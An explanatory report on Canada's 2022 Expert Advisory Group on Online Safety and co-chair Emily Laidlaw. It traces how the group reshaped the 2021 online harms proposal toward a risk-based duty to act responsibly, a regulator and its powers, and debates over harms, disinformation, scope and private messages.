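# Emily Laidlaw and Canada's 2022 Expert Advisory Group on Online Safety

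## Why the group was convened and how it worked

The Canadian government set up the Expert Advisory Group on Online Safety in March 2022 to advise it on a law about harmful online content. The group had twelve members and was co-chaired by two law professors, Pierre Trudel of the Université de Montréal and Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary. It met about once a week until June 10, and officials published summaries of its discussions without naming the speakers.

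Laidlaw held a Canada Research Chair in cybersecurity law. According to the Government of Canada's (2022) biographies of the appointees, she worked on content regulation, platform liability, privacy and freedom of expression, and had published *Regulating Speech in Cyberspace* in 2015. In 2021, on the legal blog ABlawg, she and a law student, Darryl Carmichael, had criticized the plan that the group later had to help replace. When she was appointed, she said the panel would have to "go back to the foundations" (University of Calgary, *Professor to co-chair new federal expert advisory group on online safety*, 2022).

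### The 2021 proposal

Three ministers had published that plan on July 29, 2021 and asked for comments by September 25. The Government of Canada's *Discussion guide* (2021) explained the plan for general readers, and its *Technical paper* listed what an Act should contain. The law would apply to "regulated services", which were to be large platforms such as Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and Pornhub. It would not cover telecommunications companies or private communications.

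The plan covered five categories of content: terrorist content, content that incites violence, hate speech, intimate images shared without consent, and child sexual abuse material, which officials mostly called "child sexual exploitation content". The definitions would borrow from the Criminal Code but sometimes go beyond it. For instance, the child category included recent photographs of adults who had been abused as children, if someone posted them in the context of that abuse.

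Services would have had two main duties. The first was proactive monitoring, which meant scanning users' content for the five categories without waiting for a complaint, using automated systems where useful. The second was a takedown obligation. Once a user flagged a post, the service would have had 24 hours to decide whether it met one of the definitions and, if so, make it inaccessible in Canada. Cabinet could have changed the deadline for particular types of content.

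The government also proposed two versions of a duty for services to pass information to the authorities. Under the narrower one, a service would notify the RCMP, the federal police, when it had reasonable grounds to suspect an imminent risk of serious harm. Under the broader one, it would report prescribed offences to police and send material of national security concern to the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS).

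A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commissioner, would enforce the rules. The Commissioner could recommend fines without a criminal prosecution, called administrative monetary penalties, of up to $10 million or 3% of a company's global revenue, whichever was higher. In exceptional cases, the Commissioner could ask the Federal Court to make telecommunications companies block a service that had repeatedly refused to remove terrorist content or child sexual abuse material. A separate Digital Recourse Council would hear users who had exhausted a platform's own appeals. It could order a platform to remove a post but not to restore one. If it found a post harmless, the platform would still decide what to do under its own guidelines.

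### What the critics said

Much of the criticism concerned that imbalance. Citizen Lab, a research laboratory at the University of Toronto, objected in its *Comments on the Federal Government’s Proposed Approach to Address Harmful Content Online* (2021) to a "unidirectional takedown incentive" that it thought probably unconstitutional. It also found the scope too broad, the surveillance and reporting duties dangerous, and the consultation inadequate. The timing did not help, since the ministers had released the plan two weeks before the prime minister called a federal election, as CTV News' *Clock ticking on promised but 'problematic' online harms bill* noted.

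The Government of Canada published *What We Heard*, its own account of the responses, on February 3, 2022. It had received 422 unique responses and 8,796 submissions from open campaigns. Individuals sent 350 of the unique responses, civil society and other organizations 39, industry 19, academics 13 and government bodies 2 (these add up to 423, so one figure is slightly off). Almost all respondents accepted that government had some role. Few of the individuals and organizations who welcomed the initiative supported the framework as a whole.

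The 24-hour deadline drew the most criticism. Nearly all respondents thought it was too short for content that depends on context, and a large majority expected platforms to delete lawful posts as a precaution. Some worried that platforms might instead dismiss flags in a hurry, because the plan carried no penalty for a wrong decision on a single post. Others saw the lack of a penalty as a safeguard against over-removal. A few wanted illegal sexual content removed immediately and reviewed afterwards.

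Many respondents saw proactive monitoring as a breach of privacy, and filtering posts before anyone sees them as censorship in advance. They warned against extending the law to content that is harmful but lawful. They invoked the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms (the Charter), the part of the constitution that protects freedom of expression and other rights. Several objections concerned how the measures would work together. Hostile users already flag posts by sex workers and LGBTQ2+ people to silence them, and if the law added a deadline and a duty to report, those posts could end up with the police. Most respondents doubted that blocking was necessary, effective or proportionate.

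This account relies on officials' paraphrase of the submissions, which the government did not release, though some respondents published their own. According to the report, most respondents agreed that it would be better to regulate the processes and systems that platforms use, a view that foreshadowed what came next.

During the election campaign, the governing Liberals promised a bill within 100 days of forming a government. At the end of that period, the ministers announced that they would turn to a group of experts instead (Schmitz, 2022, *Feds seek experts’ help in bid to tackle cutting-edge legal issues*).

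### The mandate and the members

The Heritage minister, Pablo Rodriguez, said he was asking the group to "go back to the drawing board", but the government already had a direction in mind. Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2022) describe a shift under way from regulating content to regulating platforms' procedures, which the experts were to explore how to carry out. The terms of reference, in the Government of Canada's *Expert Advisory Group on Online Safety*, include a section on "pivoting" to a systems-based approach.

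The risk-based approach described in the later summaries regulates a service's systems and design choices rather than its decisions on single posts. The government modelled it on the United Kingdom's duty of care, an old concept from negligence law that British ministers had adapted for online safety. The group came to prefer a "duty to act responsibly", under which services would assess the risks they create, reduce them and report on what they did. The summaries show broad support for a risk-based approach, but the government had chosen that direction before the first meeting. Members had more freedom on the details, and a few questioned the direction itself on the first day.

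The group's job was to advise, and its terms of reference excluded drafting the legislation. Officials noted on the worksheets that neither the group's advice nor the government's preliminary ideas were final.

The twelve members included four legal academics and nobody from a platform. Besides the co-chairs, the legal academics were Signa Daum Shanks, who worked on Indigenous governance and on law and economics, and Vivek Krishnamurthy, who ran an internet law clinic at the University of Ottawa. Three members studied extremism: Amarnath Amarasingam, David Morin and the clinical psychologist Ghayda Hassan. Taylor Owen and Heidi Tworek were scholars of media and platform governance. Bernie Farber chaired the Canada Anti-Hate Network, Lianna McDonald directed the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and Chanae Parsons was a community activist who worked with Black youth in Nova Scotia.

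The co-chairs had a limited role under the terms of reference, which asked them to "frame the issues for discussion". According to the announcement, they would also help with discussion and communication. Neither document gave them a casting vote or control over the published text. Each member could earn up to $27,000 including travel, plus tax, usually at a rate of $1,000 per session and $500 for preparation.

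### From worksheet to summary

Before the second numbered session, for example, officials sent the members a worksheet with a preliminary proposal and questions, and each member was to reply in writing. In that worksheet, the Government of Canada's *Session Two*, officials first acknowledged that platforms know what harmful content they carry and the government does not, which makes it hard to define categories in a statute. They nonetheless kept the five categories from 2021.

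The second session took place on April 21, from 1 to 4 pm. Eleven members attended, along with RCMP representatives and officials from four departments and the Privy Council Office (which supports the prime minister and cabinet). A week later, officials published the Government of Canada's *Summary of Session Two*, arranged by theme and without names. According to the summary, most members, "if not all", found the five categories too narrow.

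Officials then asked the group more questions in follow-up worksheets. The Government of Canada's *Supplementary Worksheet* (2022) on regulated content had the single objective of refining its scope. A similar *Supplementary Worksheet*, on legal obligations, included a summary of the group's discussion alongside the new questions.

| Date (2022) | Official label | Subject | Members present |
|---|---|---|---|
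| April 8 | Introduction | The 2021 proposal and online regulation in general | 12 |
| April 14 | Session 1 | Which services to regulate | 11 |
| April 21 | Session 2 | Which content to regulate | 11 |
| April 29 | Session 3 | Obligations on services | – |
| May 6 | Session 4 | Regulatory powers | 11 |
| May 13 | Session 5 | Risk-based approach | 11 |
| May 20 | Session 6 | Freedom of expression and other rights | 10 |
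| May 27 | Session 7 | Connection to law enforcement | 11 |
| June 3 | Session 8 | Disinformation | 11 |
| June 10 | Conclusion | Main takeaways and final advice | 10 |

The government announced nine workshops, but the table has ten. According to the Government of Canada's *Summary of Session Five*, officials added the May 13 meeting because the members wanted more time on the parts of a risk-based scheme. The other nine match the original list of topics, although the session on freedom of expression moved ahead of those on police and disinformation. The numbering can confuse the count because it leaves out the first and last meetings. An outside account, Freedom to Read's *Canadian Government’s Experts on Online Safety Submit Their Findings* (2022), also counts ten.

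### The consultation that the group did not hold

At the launch, the Government of Canada (2022) said that the experts would also take part in stakeholder engagement, "including with digital platforms". The pay schedule set aside up to $7,500 per member for this work. By April 21, many members worried that they had too little time to hear from victims' groups, civil society and industry.

On May 20 the Department of Canadian Heritage and the co-chairs proposed to drop the idea. The Government of Canada's *Summary of Session Six* gives two reasons. Time was short, and the experts had a "fundamental concern" that they were neither equipped nor best placed to run a full consultation. They would instead meet officials from a few other jurisdictions, and the government would do the wider engagement after the group finished.

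The group met representatives of the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia on June 8, after all the sessions on particular topics and two days before its last session. Canadian Heritage held 19 roundtables between July and November 2022, including one with large technology companies, and asked participants for their views on the group's advice.

Both reasons are believable, and three months was a short time. Still, respondents had criticized the 2021 plan for a lack of engagement before its release, and the group advised on its replacement without formally meeting the platforms or victims' groups. It knew about both mainly through its own members and the government's papers.

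### How to read the summaries

Officials wrote the meeting summaries from members' written answers and from audio recordings they kept for internal use. The meetings ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people report what someone said but not who said it. Members also signed a promise not to disclose one another's documents. They could still discuss the substance in public, so a badly distorted summary might have drawn a complaint, but outsiders cannot check the summaries against the recordings.

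The rule hid speakers' identities from the public but not from the officials in the meeting. CSIS sent representatives to the first session, according to the Government of Canada's *Introduction Workshop Summary*. The government's *Summary of Session Seven* records that on May 27, with the RCMP present, many members spoke of bias in law enforcement agencies. It is impossible to tell whether the officials' presence made anyone more careful.

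Words such as "some", "many" and "most" do not give exact numbers. According to the Government of Canada's *Summary of Session Eight*, most experts urged "extreme caution" about defining disinformation in law; with eleven members present, that could mean anywhere from six to ten people. "Experts" with no qualifier is even harder to interpret. It sometimes seems to mean the whole group, but elsewhere, as in the May 20 passage on outside appeals against platforms' decisions, it refers to one side of a disagreement before the text turns to "other experts".

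A difference between session summaries does not necessarily mean that members changed their minds. On April 14, in the Government of Canada's *Summary of Session One*, "many experts" suggested treating child sexual abuse material like other content. By June 10, in its *Concluding Workshop Summary* (2022), "experts" wanted a separate solution for it. Different members may have spoken, or the drafting may have changed.

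Officials said the final session was meant to bring out the range of opinion, not to reach consensus on every aspect of a framework. The few places where they did write "consensus" therefore carry some weight. For example, the Government of Canada's *Summary of Session Four* reports consensus on the need for a regulator and on administrative monetary penalties. It also reports that members disagreed about independent help with individual complaints, including an ombudsperson's office that would assist users and victims.

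The summaries offer no way to check who made a particular remark, including whether Laidlaw did, so attributing remarks to the child protection advocate or the internet lawyers based on their backgrounds is guesswork. The May 20 proposal on outreach is an exception, because officials named the co-chairs and the Department as its source.

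## The duty to act responsibly and the regulator behind it

At their last session, on June 10, the experts advised the government to base its law on a duty to act responsibly. A regulated service would assess the risks it poses to users, reduce them, report on both steps, and use what it learned from reporting in its next risk assessment. The Government of Canada's summary of the session attributes this advice to "experts", with no qualifier. Oye, in *Government to seek more input on online harms legislation throughout summer*, took that to mean that all of them agreed. That is probably right for June, although a few members had doubted the whole approach in April.

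The experts asked for "meaningful improvement, not perfection" from the cycle, and did not expect it to catch every harmful post. Services would keep testing their tools and adapt them to the results. The law could also make companies think about safety while designing a feature, an approach called "safety by design".

According to the Government of Canada's summary of the April 21 session, supporters of this approach thought a regulator could enforce duties about process more easily than duties about results, especially against foreign companies. At the earlier introductory workshop, according to the government's summary of it, doubters worried that a service would owe only an "obligation of means" (to make a proper effort) and not an "obligation of result" (to reach a set outcome), and that the government would be handing responsibility for harmful content to the private sector. Others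 answered that a successful law would impose both obligations.

### The Digital Safety Plan

In *Session Three*, the worksheet for the April 29 meeting, Canadian Heritage officials proposed that each regulated service file a Digital Safety Plan with the Digital Safety Commissioner and update it periodically. The plan would contain a risk assessment and describe what the service was doing about the risks. Regulations would specify which details to include, such as how much harmful content the service carried, how much users had been exposed to it, how much the service had reported to police, and how it measured success.

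Services would outline their plans in their terms of service and publish a report on their risks and countermeasures whenever they updated the plan. They would also have to show that they had considered users' freedom of expression, equality and privacy. Major social media platforms would also assess how their safety policies affected those rights. Officials suggested having human moderators decide complex cases as one safeguard. Every service would need a flagging and appeals system open to both people who post content and people who complain about it.

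The worksheet still used the term "duty of care", and the first obligation on its list was to "monitor for harmful content", which is odd after the reaction to proactive monitoring in 2021. Officials evidently noticed the difficulty, because in the Government of Canada's supplementary worksheet on obligations they asked whether it would be a problem for a plan to include general monitoring to test the service's measures. Some experts wanted to check every provision of the law for a hidden duty to monitor.

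Livestreaming is an example of how the cycle might work. On April 21 the experts suggested an incident response team and an age limit for livestreaming in Canada. On May 20, after a gunman in Buffalo, New York, livestreamed an attack, they added a time delay, according to the Government of Canada's summary. The service described next and all its numbers are hypothetical.

Suppose the service finds in its first assessment that anyone can open an account and broadcast within a minute, and that its moderators learn of violence only when viewers complain. In its plan, it commits to a response team on call day and night, a minimum age of 18 for broadcasters, and a 30-second delay on streams from new accounts. A year later, it reports that the team typically cut off violent streams within four minutes, but that viewers had recorded several and posted copies. The next assessment has to treat copies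 as a separate risk, and the next plan might add software that detects re-uploads of known videos. (The experts raised this problem on June 10, when they asked for a protocol to stop copies of livestreamed atrocities from spreading.) The regulator would look at whether the assessment was honest and the measures suited the risk, but would not rule on whether moderators had handled a particular stream correctly.

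A cycle like this depends on good reports, and the experts thought existing ones were poor. According to the Government of Canada's summary of the June 3 session, they complained that services publish the percentage of harmful content they remove without saying how long removal took. They also wanted companies to disclose their organizational charts, the history of their rules and the reasoning behind their decisions.

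It was less clear who should see the platforms' risk documents. The worksheet provided for public reports on risk, but on June 3 experts suggested giving risk assessments and mitigation plans to the regulator and perhaps not to the public, since malicious users could use them to get around the safeguards. Researchers might get privileged access. A week earlier, experts had mentioned publication as a way to show users how platforms meet their obligations.

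Most experts opposed making services legally liable for the content they host, partly because a company that fears lawsuits has less reason to look for risks and share what it finds. A few disagreed and saw liability as a powerful deterrent.

### A new duty or an old one

In its terms of reference, the Government of Canada described a system organized around a duty of care, under which services would have "a duty to act responsibly", without separating the two concepts. The group distinguished between them on April 14. According to the government's summary of that session, the newer term, "duty to act responsibly", came from the Canadian Commission on Democratic Expression, a panel run by the Public Policy Forum, a think tank. The term meant a separate duty, defined in the statute, to do things such as assess and minimize risks.

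In negligence law, a person who carelessly injures someone has to pay compensation only if they owed that person a duty of care. Courts have spent centuries working out who owes this duty, to whom, and what it requires. Many experts agreed that a new term would give some "breathing room" from those cases. A few added that companies might not know what a duty of care required, whereas the new statute could spell out their obligations.

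On May 20 some experts gave a different reason, based on section 35 of the constitution, which protects Indigenous and treaty rights. These rights belong to a group, and claims under the section often name both an individual plaintiff and the plaintiff's community. The experts said a duty of care is owed to a specific person, so a law built on it might address harm to individuals but miss harm to a community. A duty to act responsibly could be owed to the community.

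Parliament would still have to write the communal duty into the statute, and it could define a statutory duty of care in the same way. The stronger argument for a new term is that judges and lawyers would bring fewer old assumptions to it.

Some experts preferred the older term, "duty of care". On May 13, according to the Government of Canada's summary, they argued that companies would better understand what it required because the law already uses the concept. At the introductory workshop, a few members had also said that the public would grasp it intuitively. Both sides were therefore claiming that their term was clearer. The argument about the public is probably the better one for "duty of care", since a platform can learn little about how to assess a recommendation algorithm from negligence cases about careless drivers and doctors.

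### How much the statute should spell out

The experts disagreed more seriously about how specific the obligations should be. Supporters of a broad duty said that each service could adapt it to its own business and that a detailed statute would soon be outdated. They also saw an advantage in "creative ambiguity," as the summary of the introductory workshop calls it, because a company unsure how much the law requires may do more than the minimum.

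Others expected the opposite. They said services left to decide what acting responsibly meant would "inevitably underestimate their risk" and choose lighter measures, and the regulator would not know when a service had complied. The disagreement stemmed from how far members trusted the companies. A few did not trust the larger platforms at all and advised strongly against any self-regulation, while others thought platforms found good solutions once they had committed to act.

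Another weakness of the argument from ambiguity is that a company worried about the regulator can protect itself by deleting more. Critics had feared the same effect from the 24-hour deadline in 2021, and on May 13 some experts warned that too broad a duty could lead services to over-delete posts by marginalized groups. A company that doesn't fear the regulator can instead interpret the vague wording in its own favour.

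Codes of practice offered a compromise between the two positions. The statute would contain the duty, and the codes would explain how particular kinds of service could fulfil it. Many experts wanted the regulator to develop the codes with companies, civil society and victims' groups. They also liked the idea of regular "table-top" meetings at which these groups would review transparency reports and work out responses to hypothetical scenarios.

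Relying on codes would still have left a dispute over who should write them. On June 10, some experts doubted that industry should take part, given its interests and its power relative to victims' groups, and wanted the regulator to set minimum standards without it. The group also did not settle whether the codes should be binding. A few experts stressed on May 27 that a regulator should enforce them, according to the Government of Canada's summary of that session, but on June 3 some spoke of non-binding codes.

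Members also discussed adjusting the duty to the service. Some proposed a matrix that combined the risk a service posed with its capacity to address it. A small site hosting adult content might then face a higher standard than its size suggested, and of two equally risky services, the bigger one would have to do more. By the last session, some wanted to scale specific obligations to a service's business model rather than its size. Others wanted one broad duty that each company would calibrate for itself. A few experts suggested helping small platforms with a guide to basic steps and a regulator that would review their submissions.

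### The special duty to children

The advice on children was firmer. The June 10 summary reports, again without qualification, that experts called for a special duty to protect children, arguing that they are inherently vulnerable and that existing laws fall short online. Services would have to assess and reduce the risks they pose to children specifically. The tools discussed included safety by design, ways for users to report problems, an independent route of appeal, and deadlines for removing some content.

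The group had worked out parts of this on May 13. Experts wanted separate risk assessments for children of different ages. Many favored a test of whether a child was likely to use a service, so that a company could not escape the duty by saying its service was for adults. Some wanted to require hash matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material to stop old images from resurfacing.

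Some experts proposed calling this a "duty of special care", which revived the older term "duty of care" for children. They argued that services have a fiduciary role towards children, meaning that services must put children's interests ahead of their own. This is a much heavier obligation than assessing and reducing risk, and the summary does not explain how a company could owe it to millions of children it cannot identify.

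### The regulator's powers

A flexible duty needs oversight, and the experts largely agreed about it. They reached consensus on having a regulator and on penalties. On May 6, members also agreed that the regulator should be able to audit, inspect and investigate, and by June they had added compliance orders. But some were reluctant to give a Commissioner too much power, while others said the office needed "teeth". The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would set up a Digital Safety Commission.

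The Government of Canada's summary of the May 6 session describes two models for the Commissioner. In one, the Commissioner would deal only with risk, by auditing, inspecting and investigating services' systems. The other would add a way to handle individual complaints after harm occurred. Some experts wanted a research branch under either model. Members also considered putting the Commissioner inside the Privacy Commissioner's office, which already handles complaints and audits. The objection was that this office was already struggling to get a larger mandate and more resources.

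Auditors would need more information than a company's own account of itself. Some experts said on April 21 that nobody could judge a service's risks without information about the algorithms that distribute its content. In June the group considered whether Canada should copy the very broad audit powers in the European Union's Digital Services Act. A few experts feared that a new law would create an auditing industry.

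The government's starting figure for administrative monetary penalties was 3% of global revenue, as in 2021. Experts compared this with 6%, which the May 6 summary attributes to the United Kingdom. That looks like a mistake, since 6% is the ceiling in the EU's Digital Services Act and the British bill allowed 10%. The Canadian figure was lower than both, and a few experts thought that platforms would comply more readily if it matched them. The comparison omits the court fines of up to 4% or 5% that the government had also proposed in its 2021 technical paper for offences such as defying an order or misleading an inspector.

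Many experts wanted penalties to be higher for repeated or more serious violations, and to take account of a company's size and ability to pay. A few worried that a penalty based on a percentage of revenue would hurt small companies more than Facebook. The fixed amount in the 2021 formula would have been a bigger problem for small companies. Any company with annual revenue below about $333 million faced a maximum penalty of $10 million, even if its entire revenue was less than $10 million. A few experts suggested spending the money collected on victims' groups or on helping small platforms moderate content.

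Many members disagreed with holding executives criminally liable. They thought a company might choose the responsible executive unfairly, or dismiss that person to protect its reputation and change little else. It was also unclear whether the executive would have to live in Canada. A few members pointed out that some Canadian regulatory schemes already hold executives liable in this way. Others suggested having a compliance officer who would not be personally liable.

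Some experts would have allowed website blocking in a small set of extreme cases, for a limited time and after a judge had reviewed it. Oye noted that the group paid little attention to this power despite the objections telecommunications companies had raised in 2021. Bell, Rogers, Telus and others had said that they generally could not block single posts on a platform and would have to block whole sites, including lawful content. TekSavvy, a smaller provider, had called blocking too broad and ineffective. Oye found no discussion of blocking outside the May 6 summary, but the May 20 summary briefly mentions it among the parts of the 2021 plan that experts said raised Charter concerns.

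### Who would hear individual complaints

The group never settled whether any outside body should be able to order a platform to remove a post after the platform rejects someone's complaint. Experts largely agreed that platforms should run their own appeals and employ an internal ombudsperson to guide victims through them, though some doubted that a company's employee could be independent. On June 10 they also recommended an ombudsperson independent of the government, the platforms and the police. This office would advise victims, give them technical help and show them how to file a complaint. It would pass what it learned to the Digital Safety Commissioner, who could then investigate.

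Those in favour argued that victims need better access to justice. Many victims are uncomfortable going to the police, and even when they do, the content usually stays online. Courts are slow and expensive, and often make people relive what happened to them. Private firms exploit this gap by promising victims that they will get content taken down. The same experts said that platforms can also remove too much content, and that the groups most harmed by this have nowhere to appeal.

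Opponents thought such a body would be unworkable because it would face a huge volume of complaints and could not decide them as fast as users expect. They compared it to building a new quasi-judicial system and saw two constitutional problems. Someone would have to write legal standards for which speech must be removed, which raised Charter concerns. Provinces also have authority over most civil disputes, so a federal body that ruled on them might exceed Ottawa's powers. These experts wanted platforms to "get it right from the start", and some would have accepted complaints about patterns, such as discrimination against a particular group, but not about single posts.

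Supporters replied that the government could hardly expect platforms to handle a large volume of content while saying that a regulator could not. The comparison is not quite fair, since platforms automate much of the work and a tribunal would have to hear people, but a tribunal would also see far fewer cases. On May 6, some members proposed a test with several steps, in which a user would first have to go through the platform's own process and the content would have to be illegal. This would make the number of cases more manageable. It would also exclude lawful but harmful content, which members were unsure how such a body could handle anyway. Delays would be harder to fix, because each step that reduces the volume also takes time.

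In the supplementary worksheet on obligations, officials wrote that most experts "seemed to agree" on a compromise, an independent body for exceptional cases, as a last resort. Yet in their summaries of May 6, May 20 and June 10, they described the group as divided over the need for one. Perhaps members could accept the idea in general but not any particular version of it.

Some experts wanted separate bodies for child sexual abuse material and for intimate images shared without consent, and suggested taking down an alleged intimate image until someone proved it was lawful. Others proposed that an outside body decide only whether a platform had followed its own code of conduct. On May 27, some proposed a "cyber-judge" who would quickly issue temporary rulings on whether content was legal, and a court could later review those rulings. Other proposals were for the ombudsperson to bring victims'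 cases to court, or to start by supporting victims and take on rulings later if necessary.

Members also disagreed about whether such a body should be able to make a platform restore a post. The council that was proposed in 2021 would not have had this power. Some members considered the power necessary, while others wanted more legal analysis first because forcing a company to carry speech might itself breach the Charter.

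## Which harms, which services and whether private messages count

At the introductory workshop on April 8, some of the experts wanted the law to cover only the five categories of content in the 2021 plan, according to the Government of Canada's summary. On April 21, nearly all of them wanted it to cover more. By June 10, they disagreed about whether those categories were useful at all. The group seems to have become more divided, but the question had also changed from whether five categories were enough to whether the law should be built on categories. Nobody in the government's summary of the last session argues for covering only the five. Even members who considered specific duties for those five would have added looser duties for other content.

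### A broad idea of harm or a list

Supporters of a broad definition of harm argued that Parliament cannot list harms that nobody has seen yet. According to the Government of Canada's summary of April 21, several experts warned against an "encyclopedic" law with an ever-growing list. Some thought only the old takedown obligation had made precise categories necessary. A moderator with 24 hours to delete a post has to know what counts as harmful, whereas a service that assesses its own risks can start by looking at what is on its platform. By June, some proposed defining harm by the people who suffer it, such as children, seniors or minority groups, and mentioning types of content only as examples.

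The experts also distrusted the criminal law as a source of definitions. Some said that its definition of terrorism deals almost exclusively with Islamic terrorism. The Criminal Code's wording covers acts with any political, religious or ideological purpose, so the complaint fits how authorities have applied the definition better than the definition itself. Platforms could still repeat the bias. According to the Government of Canada's summary, a few experts warned on May 13 that services might label Black Lives Matter posts as extremist, while ISIS content that they usually remove in English stays up in Arabic.

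Other members thought that services could not manage undefined harms. Without definitions, victims would not know when they could seek redress, and police would not know what kind of material they were receiving. Vague definitions, like a vague duty, could also lead companies to remove too much content.

Some experts suggested defining content by its likely effects. According to the Government of Canada's summary of the May 20 session, they recommended an Australian test that covers material likely to seriously threaten, intimidate, harass or humiliate a child. This works well for a post aimed at a particular child, because a moderator can picture how the child would react. The test is harder to apply to what some experts called "slow violence", such as conspiracy theories that may break no platform rule in any single post but can radicalize people over time.

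Experts compared this with videos of child abuse that offenders split into separate images that each look harmless. The comparison is limited because a service can match the images to a known video, while the harm of a conspiracy theory depends on who reads it and what else they have read. Members also disagreed about how much harm online content causes. Some said on April 21 that there was little research on how people receive it. Others cited studies linking extremist content to more extreme attitudes, though they called the link catalyzing rather than causal. The government would need evidence of harm to defend a limit on expression under the Charter.

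Some harm does not come from content. In June, experts cited research showing that women see fewer online advertisements for science jobs than men do. Each advertisement is harmless, so a takedown obligation would not address the disparity, but a service could detect it through a risk assessment. The experts suggested obligations on algorithmic accountability and also wanted the law to consider user behaviour, such as running bot networks.

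Patriquin (2022) is fair to stress these disagreements in *Online-harms advisory panel’s report reveals a struggle to define the problem*. But Patriquin also reported that some members wanted separate legislation for terrorist content. In the summary, the only material that experts wanted to handle under a separate law was child sexual abuse material. Many experts wanted the future law to deal unambiguously with content that incites terrorism.

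### Disinformation

Most members wanted the law to address disinformation in some way but not to define it. They thought disinformation could incite hatred, threaten public health and weaken trust between citizens, and that leaving it out would suggest it mattered less than other harms. Yet according to the Government of Canada's summary of the June 3 session, most agreed that the government could not decide what is true online or censor content for being false, "no matter how harmful".

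A definition would put the government in that position. Most definitions also include an intent to deceive, which is hard to prove. Experts mentioned the troubled attempt to set up a Disinformation Board in the United States, and noted that the vocabulary was still changing. Officials had also been cautious, writing in *Session Eight*, Canadian Heritage's worksheet for the meeting, that there was less evidence of harm than for hate speech and no matching crime in the Criminal Code. They mainly proposed making platforms report on the problem.

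Experts suggested regulating behaviour instead, such as the use of bots, fake accounts and deepfakes (realistic fabricated video or images). A few objected that a service would still have to decide what was false before it knew which behaviour to look for. That objection is a good one for deepfakes but weaker for bots, because a service can detect that one person controls a thousand accounts without checking whether their posts are true. Others would have required actual or foreseeable harm, for example to public health or elections. This avoids a ruling on truth, but someone then has to predict a post's effect on "civic discourse", which people will dispute just as much.

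Some members thought the government could more easily justify acting against foreign states because their intent is clearer. In a later paper for Canada's Foreign Interference Commission, Laidlaw (2024) described state-backed campaigns as "challenging to detect, deter and counter". Members also considered stronger powers for emergencies, like those in the European Union's Digital Services Act. They widely agreed that any measure should be "democracy-proofed", so that neither a future Canadian government nor an authoritarian one abroad could use it to justify censoring journalists and critics.

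The April 21 summary lists "misleading political communications" among the harms that some experts would add if the law named specific types of content; others did not want it to name any. The Western Standard, relying on Blacklock's Reporter, told readers instead that "censorship advisors" wanted federal regulation of such communications. It also quoted the June 3 summary as recording that "most experts agreed that something must be done". In the summary, the same sentence adds that the government's role "must be carefully circumscribed to protect fundamental rights".

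The summaries therefore do not support the claim that members sought to censor political speech. A weaker claim, that their advice could have led to censorship, is harder to dismiss, because many members wanted the scheme to cover lawful but harmful content, and a company might delete lawful political posts to reduce its risk. Global News' *Online hate law should address 'deepfakes' and disinformation* was closer to the summaries. It attributed the point about political communications to "some experts" and reported the warning about censorship. But it also named Bernie Farber and Lianna McDonald among the members who had given the advice on disinformation, and the summaries do not show what either of them said.

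### What services would have to remove

A broad idea of harm is less alarming if services do not have to delete everything it covers. Many experts said in June that there were options between leaving a post up and taking it down. Some had given examples on May 13, such as limiting how far people can share a post, attaching a warning or demoting it in feeds.

On April 8, most members had supported moving beyond a takedown obligation, but on April 21 some still insisted on a deadline for egregious content, such as child sexual abuse material or a livestreamed killing, because they thought platforms would otherwise leave it up. Opponents replied that no single deadline suits all content, since twenty-four hours is far too long for a livestreamed attack and too short to assess hate speech. Some also said that, according to research, users download such content immediately and share it elsewhere,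 so even swift removal does not stop it from spreading.

At the last session, some experts were wary of requiring removal of anything except perhaps child sexual abuse material and explicit calls for violence. Others wanted to require removal of more kinds of content and preferred removing too much to removing too little, which went further than the advocates of takedown had gone in April. Still others thought any removal duty was incompatible with a risk-based approach and could disproportionately affect marginalized groups. Some members pointed out that these groups had also suffered most from the lack of regulation.

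In the Government of Canada's supplementary worksheet on obligations, officials asked whether a service could act responsibly while leaving illegal content up. The group did not agree on an answer.

Child sexual abuse material was the clearest case for a separate rule, but many experts opposed one on April 14 because they expected platforms to demand special treatment for other categories too, according to the Government of Canada's summary. According to the summary of the May 6 session, a few suggested a notice-and-takedown system that might cover only this material and very clear violent content. By June, the recorded balance of opinion had shifted, and some favoured a deadline for removal.

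Supporters of a separate rule argued that context does not matter for this material, whereas the Charter may protect hate speech in some settings. That is a good reason for a stricter rule, since no caption or purpose makes such an image acceptable to share. But recognizing the material can still require context, as in the experts' example of the split videos.

### How far down the law should reach

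Engineers describe the internet as a "stack", with the apps people use at the top and the companies that store websites and carry traffic further down. In *Session One*, Canadian Heritage's worksheet for April 14, officials proposed to regulate only part of the top, namely services whose primary purpose is communication between people. They would have excluded telecommunications companies, cloud hosting, private messaging and businesses such as Airbnb, Uber and Peloton.

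The experts wanted a broader scope from the start. Many saw reasons to consider Airbnb, gaming platforms and Cloudflare, a content delivery network that keeps copies of websites on many servers so that pages load quickly. A few said that violent extremists were moving to video games, file-sharing sites and live audio apps. CTV News' *Advisory panel calls for Liberals' online hate law to cover Airbnb* (2022) included Airbnb's reply that conversations on its platform are with landlords about accommodation.

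Members disagreed on how to define the services covered. Some favoured the American term "interactive computer service", which also appears in Canada's trade agreement with the United States and Mexico. Others did not want to import American case law, or feared that the term would cover companies that only transmit data.

Officials then listed 18 kinds of service in the Government of Canada's supplementary worksheet on regulated services and asked whether those lower in the internet stack could identify harmful content. On May 13, the experts reached no consensus on which services to include. Some thought other laws already dealt with online marketplaces, while others pointed out that marketplaces' reviews and recommendation algorithms can also spread harmful content. By June 10, the experts again agreed on a broad range, including app stores, web hosts and content delivery networks. It would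 cover a company that hosted several blogs, but not a person with a blog.

The officials' question was a good one, because a content delivery network generally cannot edit a customer's website. If it finds one illegal post, it may have to choose between doing nothing and dropping the whole site. Supporters of broad coverage had said on April 21 that each company's duties would match its function, and that lower-level services would write policies and justify their operational decisions. Those duties seem workable, but they would rarely get a particular post removed.

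Officials had also proposed sorting services into three categories: the largest social media companies, less risky services, and adult sites. Some experts objected that companies would dispute their category and that harmful content would move to services with lighter duties. They preferred to make each service demonstrate its level of risk, with stricter duties for the riskiest. A bill introduced in 2026 distinguishes between kinds of service. Gratton's *Bill C-34 at a glance* lists them as social media, chatbots and online services.

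### Private messages

The government's starting position was to exclude private messages, even on platforms it would otherwise regulate. For instance, the rules would cover Facebook's news feed but not Facebook Messenger. On April 14, many experts disagreed, saying that people often share terrorist content and child sexual abuse material privately and that excluding private messages would leave much of the harm unaddressed. The experts agreed that the boundary between public and private communication is blurry, since a "private" group can be large.

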